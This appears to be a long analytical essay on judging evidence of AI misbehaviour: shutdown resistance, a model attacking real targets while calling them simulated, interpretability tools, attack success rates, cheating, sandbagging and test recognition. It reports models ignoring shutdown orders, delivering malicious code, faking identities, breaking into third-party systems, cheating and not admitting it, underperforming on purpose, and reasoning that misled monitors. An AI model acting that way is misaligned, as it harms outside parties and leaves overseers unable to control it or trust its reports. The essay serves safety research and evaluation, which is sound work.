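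Rajamanoharan and Nanda showed that the first transcripts were consistent with both self-preservation and an attempt to finish the assigned work. Palisade's later results showed that ambiguous instructions cannot explain every case. Those results still leave the motive open, because a model that ignores a clear order may be protecting itself or merely completing its task. An overseer who needs to be able to switch a model off should worry in either case, but the remedies may differ.

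The same test applies to Mythos 5. Clear instructions helped a great deal, since a fresh reminder of the scope stopped it 90% of the time. But ambiguity is a poorer explanation for the three copies that attacked after reading that they must not.

### Lessons from apes

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI had warned about this kind of evidence in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on AI scheming, a model's covert pursuit of goals its developers do not share, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. In their view, researchers in both fields attributed human traits to their subjects too readily, relied too much on anecdotes, and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for.

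The best-known chimpanzee in that research was Nim Chimpsky. The psychologist Herbert Terrace at first thought that Nim was producing sentences in sign language, but then he studied the videotapes and found that many of the signs followed prompts from the trainers. The tapes were genuine, but they became informative only when Terrace looked at what the trainers were doing just before each sign. To interpret a striking line in a model's transcript, the reader should likewise look at what the prompt asked for, what options the model had, and how many other runs contain nothing of the kind.

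One reply to this critique is that an anecdote can be enough when the claim is modest. A single authentic transcript of a model inventing identities to deceive a maintainer proves that the model can do this without being told to, and if the harm is severe, that may justify action. The critique still applies to claims about motive and frequency. The 2026 investigations are clearly better evidence for those claims than a collection of quotations, because they include control conditions, repeated runs and comparisons between models. Their vocabulary is still open to criticism. "Motivated reasoning" is a term from human psychology, and it is safest to read it as a label for the measured pattern, in which the errors all favour continuing, without assuming that a model has motives like a person's.

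### Would it happen in ordinary use?

Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of AISI's 43 runs, or 21%, but all of those runs used the same challenge. To test whether the behavior was limited to that challenge, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 varied hacking scenarios in a simulated environment. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, so the behavior was not limited to that challenge. However, all 100 scenarios involved hacking, with the usual filters against cyberattacks switched off, and the researchers say they have no evidence about other kinds of work. In an earlier overview of its research, AISI said that finding out whether models will misbehave is a significantly harder scientific problem than finding out what they can do.

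Järviniemi and colleagues advise against disregarding what a model does in a simulated test just because it has correctly written "this is a simulation." In both sets of incidents, models wrote the same thing while attacking real targets, and OpenAI has reported that its models wrote it in 0.76% of its internal traffic from actual use. The advice is sound, but an overseer can still give a model's conduct in a simulation less weight than the same conduct on a real network.

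### When can attack success rates be compared?

Red-teamers who collect thousands of transcripts usually reduce them to an attack success rate, the share of attacks that produced harmful behaviour. Readers use these rates to rank models by safety or attacks by strength. Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many such rankings have no sound basis. Two rates can be compared only if they estimate the same quantity and the measurements are valid for both systems.

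The first condition often fails because teams count attempts differently. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of working each time. A team that tries it once per request will report a success rate of 1%. A team that tries the same attack 50 times per request, and counts a success if any attempt works, will report about 39%, provided the attempts are independent. This makes the attack look far more powerful than it does in the first team's report. The rates will also differ if one team asks for mildly rude jokes and the other for help with serious crimes, even if both call their requests "harmful".

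The second condition concerns the judge, usually another language model, that decides whether an attack worked. Suppose two models both give harmful answers to 20% of requests. The judge catches 90% of the first model's harmful answers, which are written plainly, but only half of the second's, which open with a disclaimer. If the judge never flags a harmless answer, the reported rates will be 18% and 10%, and the second model will look much safer than it is. Collecting more transcripts would make both figures more precise but would not close the gap between them.

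Even a fair comparison of rates doesn't show why an attack didn't happen. In AISI's 100 scenarios, neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 5.5 delivered malicious code to an outsider. The reasons in Opus 5.5's chain of thought for holding back were mostly that the attack was out of scope or harmful, while those in GPT-5.5's were mostly practical obstacles. These stated reasons may not be the actual ones, but an overseer who expects the obstacles to disappear in real use has less reason to be reassured by GPT-5.5's result.

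## What does an interpretability output show about a model's internal state?

A model's stated reasons for attacking a target, or for leaving it alone, may not be its actual reasons. Interpretability researchers try to find the actual reasons by reading the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer for each token. An interpretability output can be a genuine record of those numbers and still mislead, because somebody has to turn the numbers into words such as "deception" or "doubt".

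### From numbers to words

| Tool | What the software computes | What people add |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A weighted sum of the numbers in an activation | The name of whatever a high sum is supposed to detect |
| Sparse autoencoder | A few directions that add up to roughly the same activation | A label for each direction |
| Natural language autoencoder | A text from which a second model can roughly rebuild the activation | The assumption that the text is a true description |
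| Word-based lens | A score for every word on a fixed list | The assumption that a high-scoring word names something the model is considering |

To build a linear probe, researchers collect activations from examples they have already labelled, such as honest and deceptive answers, and fit weights *w* and a constant *b* that separate the two groups. The probe scores a new activation *h* by computing *w*·*h* + *b*, and a high score means that *h* resembles the activations labelled "deceptive". *For What Reason?* (2026) uses probes for other properties, predicting a model's answer and the sentiment of a clause. A probe always gives the same activation the same score, but the name "deception" comes from the researchers' labels. If most of the deceptive examples were about money and most of the honest ones were not, the probe may be detecting the topic of money rather than deception.

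A sparse autoencoder learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum, *h* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …, in which the *d*'s are directions (features) from a large learned dictionary and nearly all the *z*'s are zero. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, training rewards only accurate rebuilding from a few directions, whether or not anyone can understand them. Afterwards, a person or a language model names each direction by looking at the text on which it is most active. Researchers usually test the name by using it to predict where else the direction will be active, but a name can pass this test even if it describes something merely correlated with the direction's function. Anthropic also reports that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations to review, many of which concern syntax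 and other matters irrelevant to safety.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the third tool in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. The verbaliser writes a short text about one activation, and the reconstructor produces an estimate of that activation from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for reducing the squared distance between the original activation and the estimate. The NLAs for three Claude models recovered 60–80% of the variation among activations.

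That objective does not require the text to be true or even readable. The text is readable largely because the researchers first trained the verbaliser on summaries in which Claude imagined what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their instructions for these summaries were deliberately leading. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), was less guarded, and its subtitle described the method as turning "Claude's thoughts into text".

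The logit lens, the simplest word-based lens, treats an activation from the middle of the model as if it came from the end and lists the tokens it would make likely. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which corrects for the layers in between. It estimates how a tiny change in the activation would alter the chance of producing each token, now or later, on average across a thousand prompts. The template lens, or T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word.

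A concept may be missing from a lens's output simply because the lens's concept bank didn't include it. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), one Template Lens had a bank of 12,800 concepts, which covered only 10.8% of the fill-in-the-blank tests the researchers had prepared.

### What the reading might support

Suppose an NLA produces the text "the network is real" at a point where the model has written that the network is simulated. An overseer could use it to support any of four claims:

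1. The reading is reproducible.
2. The activation contains information that the network is real.
3. The model uses that information.
4. The model believes the network is real, or intends to attack a real target.

Reproducibility is the easiest to test. The verbaliser chooses its words partly at random, so researchers can run it several times on the same activation. Retraining the tool is a harder test. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers trained one type of sparse autoencoder from three random starting points and used each version to edit a model's choice of verb. The success rate was 3.3% with one version and 17.6% with another. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) chose not to use one of their own tests to compare types of NLA because the results varied so much between training runs.

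Researchers need controls to show that information is present. One control is a second probe trained on arbitrary labels, which measures how well a probe can score when there is nothing to find. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essayist's native language. Under almost all of 32 wordings of the question, Qwen guessed more accurately from an NLA's descriptions of Qwen's activations than from the documents. The activations evidently held information that the model could not or would not report when asked. The much larger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than Qwen from the documents alone, so a more capable model could find the information in the text too.

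A model may contain information that it never uses, so researchers have to intervene on the model to show that it uses the information. In activation patching, they replace one activation with the activation the model produced on a different input, then see whether the answer changes. Šekrst and Geld describe a similar experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When researchers replaced a feature labelled "Texas" with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The experiment would probably have exposed a wrong label.

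Fraser-Taliente and colleagues adapted this test to NLAs. An NLA's text at the end of a couplet's first line suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, along with some related words, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The rhyme changed about half the time. This is decent evidence that the plan was real and that the NLA's text described part of it.

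Belief and intention are much harder to establish. In another experiment, the system prompt hinted that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus 4.6 gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the NLA's text and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. Steering in a random direction had less effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence of a latent belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the model would have responded the same way if the activation held a copy of the instructions or just a leaning towards certain outputs.

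One altered choice cannot decide between these possibilities. A belief should change with the evidence and guide many kinds of action, including some the researchers had not considered when they found it. Testing for a belief would therefore take a series of interventions, with predictions written down beforehand.

Models with planted traits partly avoid the problem, because the researchers already know the right answer. Anthropic had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the program that scored its answers during training, and to conceal this. Auditing agents with an NLA could discover the cause of its behavior without seeing the training data, whereas sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But the researchers had trained the NLA on a layer where earlier work had found a relevant feature, and somebody auditing an ordinary model would not know which layer to read.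 NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned the model's individual biases but not the motive that connected them.

### Genuine outputs that misled

Saliency methods highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier's output, but a convincing map may not reflect what the classifier has learned. In the classic demonstration, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a classifier's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer. Some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, still highlighted nearly the same parts of the picture after the classifier had lost much of what it had learned. Their maps had looked convincing because they traced the outline of the bird or the dog, which is in the photograph regardless of what the classifier has learned. Other methods, such as plain gradients, passed the test.

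In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. In automated scoring, the labels for the resulting features did about as well as labels for features from trained models. Text contains patterns, such as recurring words, that can survive a pass through random weights. A high label score is therefore poor evidence that the features reflect anything the model learned.

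*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports a test of whether copying the values of five features from one sentence into another would make the model prefer a different verb. With a standard sparse autoencoder on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, this worked for none of 512 prompts, the same as the random comparison. With two modified versions of the autoencoder, it worked for 9.1% and 7.1%. GPT-2 is fairly good at matching verbs to their subjects, so it must get the information from somewhere, and the five features either missed that information or held too little of it to change the model's preference.

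*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), by the philosophers B. A. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, examined probes that were supposed to show whether a model held a statement to be true. Probes trained on plain statements did well on similar ones, but their accuracy fell to around chance on statements containing "not", so they had not learned to detect truth. Another type of probe was trained without labels to find a property that a statement and its negation could not share. The paper points out that truth is only one such property, and that being widely believed is another.

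Later probes have done better on narrower tasks. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) that their probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chats. Earlier work lacked error rates of this kind. However, the researchers had set up the situations in which the model deceived, and ordinary chats are an easy comparison. A harder comparison, using honest answers about deception, would test whether the probe was responding to the topic rather than to the deception.

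NLAs face a version of the saliency problem, because a text about an activation may describe only what the model has been reading. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools that read activations, including NLAs, could help predict how a model's behaviour would change after an edit to its prompt. None of them beat a predictor that had only the transcript, even after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night tuning each tool. The NLA's text explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the model's behaviour. It usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, so the predictor had to guess whether they were connected.

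The same kinds of tools had clearly helped with models fine-tuned to have one narrow trait. Tests on planted traits may therefore overstate how well the tools work on ordinary models, much as firearms examiners did better in studies where the right gun was always present. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. In their test of whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, neither a better design nor training beyond the early stages helped the NLA.

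Šekrst and Geld explain how a false description can get a good score. A text might describe an activation as a response to words such as "sorry" and add that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words about "sorry" may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. The claim about the model's purpose raises the score only if its wording brings the rebuilt activation closer to the original, and a false claim with similar wording might raise it just as much.

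Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a partial answer. They deleted individual claims from NLA texts and found that removing true claims damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones. But the difference was noisy, and they tested only claims about the text the model had read, not about what the model was doing with it. The share of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training, whereas a stronger check would have reduced it.

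### Did Mythos 5 have private doubts?

During the test in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package, the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic used an NLA and a T-lens to look for doubts the model had not written down. The September 2026 assessment gives three main figures.

The model explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 of its actions. For 44 of these (19%), the NLA's text contained a signal that the environment was real, although the model had written nothing nearby that questioned whether it was simulated. At one point the model wrote that it was at a simulated Stripe checkout page, while the NLA's text described a "real Stripe Checkout page" that had loaded.

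Hidden doubt is one of at least three possible explanations for this. "Real" can also mean that a page loaded properly instead of returning an error. Or the verbaliser may have inferred this itself, since it is a copy of a language model and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it could infer more than the activation contains. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw this run's outputs out of context, they judged most of them to be signs of a real system. A verbaliser given an activation full of details about Stripe might make the same judgment, even if the model that produced the activation never did.

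Interpreting the 19% also requires a baseline. Anthropic could run the same NLA on Mythos 5 in an environment that really is simulated, at points where the model correctly says so. If the signal also appeared in 19% of those actions, its likelihood ratio would be 1, and the 44 cases would be no evidence of doubt.

In the T-lens result, representations of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were elevated at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, against 8.2% in a matched control. About eight of every 12 positions with the signal would therefore have had it anyway. The gap may be real, but Anthropic gives no margin of error, and neighbouring positions in a sentence are far from independent. The T-lens also measures resemblance to activations that come before a word like "perhaps", so the signal could reflect a stylistic hedge that the model nearly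 wrote.

The third figure comes from the model's answers to follow-up questions. Anthropic examined 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 said its actions were harmless and its environment simulated, and found a stable sign of rationalisation in 103 (4%). A sign counted as stable only if at least ten tokens in the answer showed it in at least three of five runs of the NLA. One of the NLA's texts described the model as "building a justification for continuing".

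Anthropic itself offers a benign reading. In these answers, the model was writing out an argument that its surroundings were simulated, and it would probably have continued with the task afterwards. "Building a justification for continuing" may therefore accurately describe the visible text without revealing any hidden reasoning.

The meaning of the 103 count also depends on the method's false-alarm rate. At a rate of 1%, about 24 of the 2,430 answers would show the signal by mistake, and at 4%, about 97 would. Nobody has published the rate for this signal in this model. Bazzani and Mossing found a rate of about 1% for signs of invented data in Qwen3-8B. In two of 50 transcripts of ordinary programming work, or 4%, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test. Both transcripts were conversations about designing tests, so in those cases the NLA does seem to have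 been describing the topic.

Anthropic ran a control on the unreleased research model that had broken into strangers' systems. In 225 of 300 answers, the model said it would not proceed against a real target, but in 210 of those it proceeded anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. Ten of the 210 showed the rationalisation signal. Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped.

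This control is weaker than it sounds because an answer that ends in stopping contains no argument for continuing, so the signal would be absent under the benign reading too. There may also have been few such answers. If they were the other 15 of the 225, and the signal occurred at the same rate as in the 210, there would be a 48% chance that none of them showed it. A more useful control would be an honest, correct argument that a simulated target is simulated.

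The NLA consistently signalled rationalisation at only one point in the research model's original chain of thought, after the model had established that its internet access was real. Anthropic found no sign elsewhere that the model was withholding doubts.

Anthropic calls the results for Mythos 5 "inconclusive on their own but weakly suggestive", warns that NLAs can invent things, and does not treat either tool's result as decisive. This assessment seems about right, though perhaps a little generous to the evidence. The rationalisation signals appeared in repeated runs, so they are reproducible in a limited sense, and there is some evidence that information about realism or uncertainty was present. But Anthropic describes editing only the transcript, not the activations, so the readings can't show that a hidden doubt affected what Mythos 5 did, let alone that the model knew it was attacking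 somebody real.

If the tools had found nothing, they could still have missed something. In a test where Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues detected suspicion of a test less often with the NLA than by reading what the model wrote. They had sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, but the NLA's texts did not mention the suspicion even right beside the passages where the model expressed it.

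### Which tools have known error rates?

No current interpretability tool meets PCAST's standard of foundational validity for showing that a model believed or intended something. That standard requires measuring a method's accuracy on realistic samples, but researchers cannot count how often a reading is wrong because they have no independent way to learn what an ordinary model believes.

Probes come closest to meeting the standard when the claims are more modest. If a probe flags requests for help with a cyberattack, anyone can read the requests and count its mistakes. It could meet the standard for that purpose if several groups tested it on realistic traffic. An overseer would still have to check that the developer used the same probe, layer and threshold in the case at hand, which PCAST calls "validity as applied".

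Sparse autoencoders don't yet provide reliable evidence of a model's internal state, because researchers can't assume that the model learned or uses a feature just because it is well labelled. They can still help researchers find a feature, provided somebody then tests it by intervention.

Bazzani and Mossing's work comes closest to a black-box study of NLAs. For the hint test, they collected 438 wrong answers that the hint had caused and 438 that it had not. They told the two apart by removing the hint and asking again. But they studied only one small model, and the NLAs made false claims often enough that the researchers added a training stage to reduce them. Longer training made some results worse even as reconstruction kept improving. PCAST also wanted studies by people with no stake in the outcome, but Mossing works at Anthropic and co-wrote the original NLA paper.

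The J-lens has had more outside testing, with mixed results. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, reports a successful replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the J-lens performed worse than the older logit lens at all 11 layers of the small version of GPT-2 and at 22 of 23 layers of the medium one. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so this result is weak evidence about Claude, but it shows that a lens has to be validated again for each kind of model. A reader who commented on the review had tried the J-lens on a model known to follow hints without admitting it. As a detector, it scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a method based on counting words in the transcript, but the gap was smaller than the reader's preset margin for an improvement.

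According to the review, the J-lens is clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less useful for validating them. The same is true of NLAs at present. Investigators can use a tool to decide where to look without knowing its error rate.

### When agreement counts

Some researchers think weak interpretability tools can compensate for one another's faults. When the NLA and the T-lens indicate similar concepts, Anthropic regards this as "meaningful evidence" that such a concept is present in the activations. The review supports even unreliable techniques because "they can be used to confirm each other".

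The argument is sound if the tools make independent mistakes. Suppose two tools each give a signal in 60% of cases where a concept is present and 30% of cases where it is absent. Each signal has a likelihood ratio of 2, and if both tools give one, the combined ratio is 4. With ten such tools, it would be about 1,000. But if the second tool gives a signal in 90% of the cases where the first does, whether or not the concept is present, the combined ratio is still 2 and the second signal adds no evidence.

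NLAs and word-based lenses probably fall between these extremes. According to the review, NLAs and the J-lens are likely to be correlated because both rely on how the model represents words, but their agreement still supports each of them somewhat. Both also read activations produced by the same passage, so a passage full of arguments about simulations could lead both to produce output about simulations. Repeating a measurement cannot fix a shared flaw of this kind, just as a second laboratory measuring the same seven elements could not have fixed the flaw in bullet-lead analysis.

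For Mythos 5, it isn't even clear that the tools' results matched. The NLA's texts indicated that the environment was real, while the T-lens picked up words for uncertainty, which is a different concept. Anthropic reports one rate for actions and another for token positions, and does not say how often the two results fell on the same passage.

Agreement between two methods is much stronger evidence when they would fail for different reasons. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and NLA texts mentioned Russian long before the model switched. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected a fault in the training data and searched it, finding translated prompts paired with untranslated answers. This supports the NLA texts because, although an NLA can invent details about a user, it could not have put those examples in the training data.

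The Mythos 5 assessment also has a check of this kind. Anthropic found, in an experiment that didn't depend on reading activations, that stronger evidence that the network was real changed the model's writing much more than its actions. This experiment provides most of the evidence against the explanation that the model simply believed it was in a simulation. Removing all three activation readings from the assessment would weaken that case very little.

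## What does an evaluation log show about a model's safety?

No current tool can establish what a model believes, so overseers rely mostly on what it does in tests. An evaluation log records the results, and most readers go straight to the score. The score depends on the model, but also on how the testers drew out its abilities, which tasks they set, and what rule they used to score the answers.

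After Claude Mythos 5 attacked real targets, Anthropic and AISI each built simulated hacking challenges to find out how often Claude models would behave this way. Both sets of results date from autumn 2026.

| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Anthropic: did anything severely harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
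| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Someone could truthfully report that Opus 5 misbehaves in 1% of tests, or in 31%. Much of the gap probably comes from the scoring rule. Besides planting malicious code, Anthropic counted faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system as misbehaviour. In AISI's runs, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Opus 4.8 created a fake identity 27% of the time, more than three times as often as it tried to deliver malicious code. The tasks also differed, and Anthropic warns that its rates are probably higher than a fixed set of scenarios would produce, because the AI program running its tests was trying to bring out bad behaviour.

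Testers use "elicitation" to mean everything they do to draw out a model's abilities, including the prompt, tools, time limit and number of attempts. AISI chose permissive conditions for its hacking tests to find out what models can do, including whether attackers could misuse them.

### Does the test measure what it is named after?

Construct validity is how well a test measures the trait it is meant to measure. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for traits such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. Nobody can directly observe "safety" or "honesty" in a language model either.

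A test can mismeasure a trait by leaving out part of it or by measuring something else. The 500 blunt requests leave out most of what "safety" covers, and a scorer that counts apologies measures politeness. Researchers can check for such faults by testing whether the scores agree with other measures of the same trait, whether they merely track a different trait, and whether they predict behaviour outside the test.

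Many AI benchmarks do poorly on these checks. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, and found recurring weaknesses in how the benchmarks defined what they measured, chose tasks and scored answers. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated closely with models' general ability. A developer could therefore report progress on "safety" when it had only built a more capable model. This makes those benchmarks weak evidence that any safety work succeeded, though they still have some value, because a more capable model may really make fewer harmful mistakes.

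Mythos 5 is an example of a model whose test scores failed to predict its safety. Anthropic trained one version on some tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where it rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained another version without those tasks. The version without them scored slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation the company had seen between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now calls removing the tasks a mistake.

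The tests did not cover the conditions that mattered in this episode. Anthropic says it had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no intended solution within its scope. The episode shows that similar scores are weak grounds for treating two models as equally safe in conditions the test left out. It does not prove that a better test would have changed the decision, because nobody knows how the other version would have behaved on the open internet.

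### When a pass comes from cheating

A model may score highly on a test of ability by avoiding the task it was meant to do. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked for cheating attempted it in some of AISI's hacking tests. AISI defines cheating as doing something out of scope or against the rules to reach the goal by an unintended shortcut, whether or not the model intends to deceive. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that were not the target, and probed the testing software to see if it would leak the answer.

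Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports how often each model attempted to cheat in 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Many of these attempts may have failed, although the headline says the models cheated. The rates are lower limits because AISI found the attempts with an AI monitor, which can miss some. More capable models did not consistently attempt to cheat more or less often, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter as well as ability.

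Models sometimes pass an evaluation task without showing the ability it was meant to test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old transcripts and found models that had looked up published walkthroughs of hacking challenges. Others had crashed a server by flooding it with traffic instead of exploiting the weakness the task was about. Crashing a server takes some ability, but recording it as a pass would credit the model with exploiting the weakness, which is usually harder.

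An evaluation log can show that a model cheated without showing exactly how much the cheating raised its score. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, and reviewers find that it looked up the answers to 15. Its score without cheating would be between 45 and 60, because it might have solved some of the 15 without help. Narrowing that range would require running those 15 tasks again without internet access.

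The same transcript can weaken one claim about a model and support another. If a model looks up the answer during a hacking test, the transcript is weaker evidence that it can hack but stronger evidence that it will break rules to finish a task. An overseer who only deletes cheated runs from the total loses the evidence of rule-breaking.

AISI manually reviews the transcripts behind its published ability scores, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated the scores. It had good reason not to rely on asking the models whether they had cheated, because they did not consistently admit their attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their chains of thought often contained nothing about the cheating.

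A model's reasoning can also mislead automated review, as Mythos 5's talk of a simulation misled some of Anthropic's monitors. In the transcript where the model published malicious code, one monitor flagged only about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the rate rose to about 50%. Without the reasoning, a monitor may also flag more innocent actions, so removing it is not a complete remedy. But running a monitor both ways takes little extra work, and an overseer can then read the transcripts where the two results differ widely.

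### When a failure shows little

A legitimate pass shows that the model can do the task under the test conditions, but a failure shows only that it did not do so on that occasion. In tests for dangerous abilities, a failure is also the reassuring result, so both the developer and a hurried regulator have a motive to accept it.

To set an upper limit on a model's ability, testers need tasks hard enough for it to fail and some reason to think that better elicitation would not have helped. In June, METR (2026) tried to find such a limit for Mythos 5 using 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested had solved, and METR reported that it could not bound the model's abilities with these tasks. To do so by testing alone, METR would have had to develop more hard tasks.

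METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the test, in which the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices in an open-ended research task. It also relied on trends across earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic. An overseer who cited the 38 tasks as proof of a limit would be claiming more than METR did.

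A test run can also end before the model has shown what it will do. In AISI's simulated challenges, Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that 153 of its 200 runs reached the limit on how much text the model can handle before reaching the limit on turns. Järviniemi and colleagues think it could have misbehaved more often in longer runs, so the 8% in the table may be too low. Opus 5 reached that text limit in only 6 of 500 runs, so the gap between the two models is probably wider than the table shows.

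Some tasks cannot be completed. When AISI misconfigured one of its hacking tests, the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing system. In another test, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its target by giving it the same network address as another machine. The model recognised that the task was impossible and tried to stop, but a fault in Anthropic's testing software prevented it. It tried to stop seven more times, and also broke into a third party's computer. A log that recorded only "flag not found" would omit the broken task, the attempts to give up and the break-in.

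Finally, a model may fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed in *AI Sandbagging* (2024) that prompts could make leading models of the time do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while still doing well on general ones. Most of the evidence, including theirs, comes from models that researchers instructed or trained to underperform. It shows that a low score can be deliberate, but not how often models underperform without such instructions or training.

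Deliberate failure, or sandbagging, is difficult to detect from scores alone. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team at AISI and its partners trained some models to underperform, and another team could not reliably identify them, partly because a sandbagging model can imitate a weaker one. A little extra training on correct answers brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so a jump in the score did not prove that a model had been. This ambiguity matters less to an overseer who wants to know what a model can do, because the higher score is the better estimate whatever the reason for the lower one.

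### Thinking a target is fake, and thinking someone is watching

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of recognition that can bias a score in opposite directions.

A model has simulation awareness when it concludes that the people or systems it deals with are not real. It may then attack a fake company when it would have left a real one alone, so the test makes it look worse than it would be in use. A model has evaluation awareness, in the sense used here, when it recognises that testers are checking its alignment, meaning whether it acts as intended and keeps to its limits. It may then behave better than usual, so the test makes it look safer than it would be in use.

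In Anthropic's simulated hacking challenges, models showed clear signs of recognizing the simulation. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. In about three-quarters of those harmful runs, its chain of thought described the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but described the people as bots or actors. It never did severe harm after stating that both the infrastructure and the people were real. The newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, also did harm only when they described the environment as a simulation.

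These statements were correct, which makes the rates difficult to interpret. Anthropic acknowledges that its scenarios may have given themselves away, for example through messages from supposed humans that read as if a language model had written them, as one had. For the newer models, the harm rate is the product of two numbers:

harm rate = chance of calling the setting simulated × chance of harm after doing so

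Opus 5's 31% could be 62% × 50% or 40% × 78%. A more convincing test, or a real network, should reduce the first percentage in each product but not necessarily the second. Anthropic reports that both were lower for the newer models than for Mythos 5, but gives no figures for either. With those figures, an overseer could estimate the harm rate in a setting that the model was less likely to dismiss as fake.

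The newer models did harm only after saying the setting was simulated. This would be reassuring if they could reliably tell a real target from a fake one, but Mythos 5 failed to do so. These tests cannot measure this ability because every target in them was fake.

In AISI's 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but it stated in 89% of runs that the results it received were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for the other models. Järviniemi and colleagues say that Astra might have acted differently in a real exercise, though its attacks were still outside its instructions. They are more confident about Mythos 5, which called the outside services real more often than simulated.

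### Better training or better recognition of tests?

The newer Claude models clearly did better than Mythos 5 in both sets of tests, either because Anthropic trained them better or because they had learned to recognise alignment tests and behaved well when they were being tested. Anthropic favours the first explanation, while AISI says nobody can confidently attribute the improvement to training when the models recognise tests so much more often.

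Anthropic's best evidence comes from an experiment in which it took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it with more of the alignment tasks that teach a model to accept failure. Biased reasoning was scored from 1 (best) to 10 in 12 scenarios run five times each. The midway copy averaged about 5.2 before the further training, the finished Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the copy trained with extra alignment tasks about 2.8. Because the last two models started from the same midway copy, this is much better evidence than a comparison of two separately built models.

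It still doesn't rule out the rival explanation. The extra training rewarded the model for giving up on impossible tasks, and the scenarios put models under similar pressure to break the rules to complete a task. The copy might have learned restraint, how to recognise situations in which Anthropic rewards restraint, or both, since the training that improves a model's conduct may also teach it to spot the tests. Checking how often each branch suspected a test would be a useful start.

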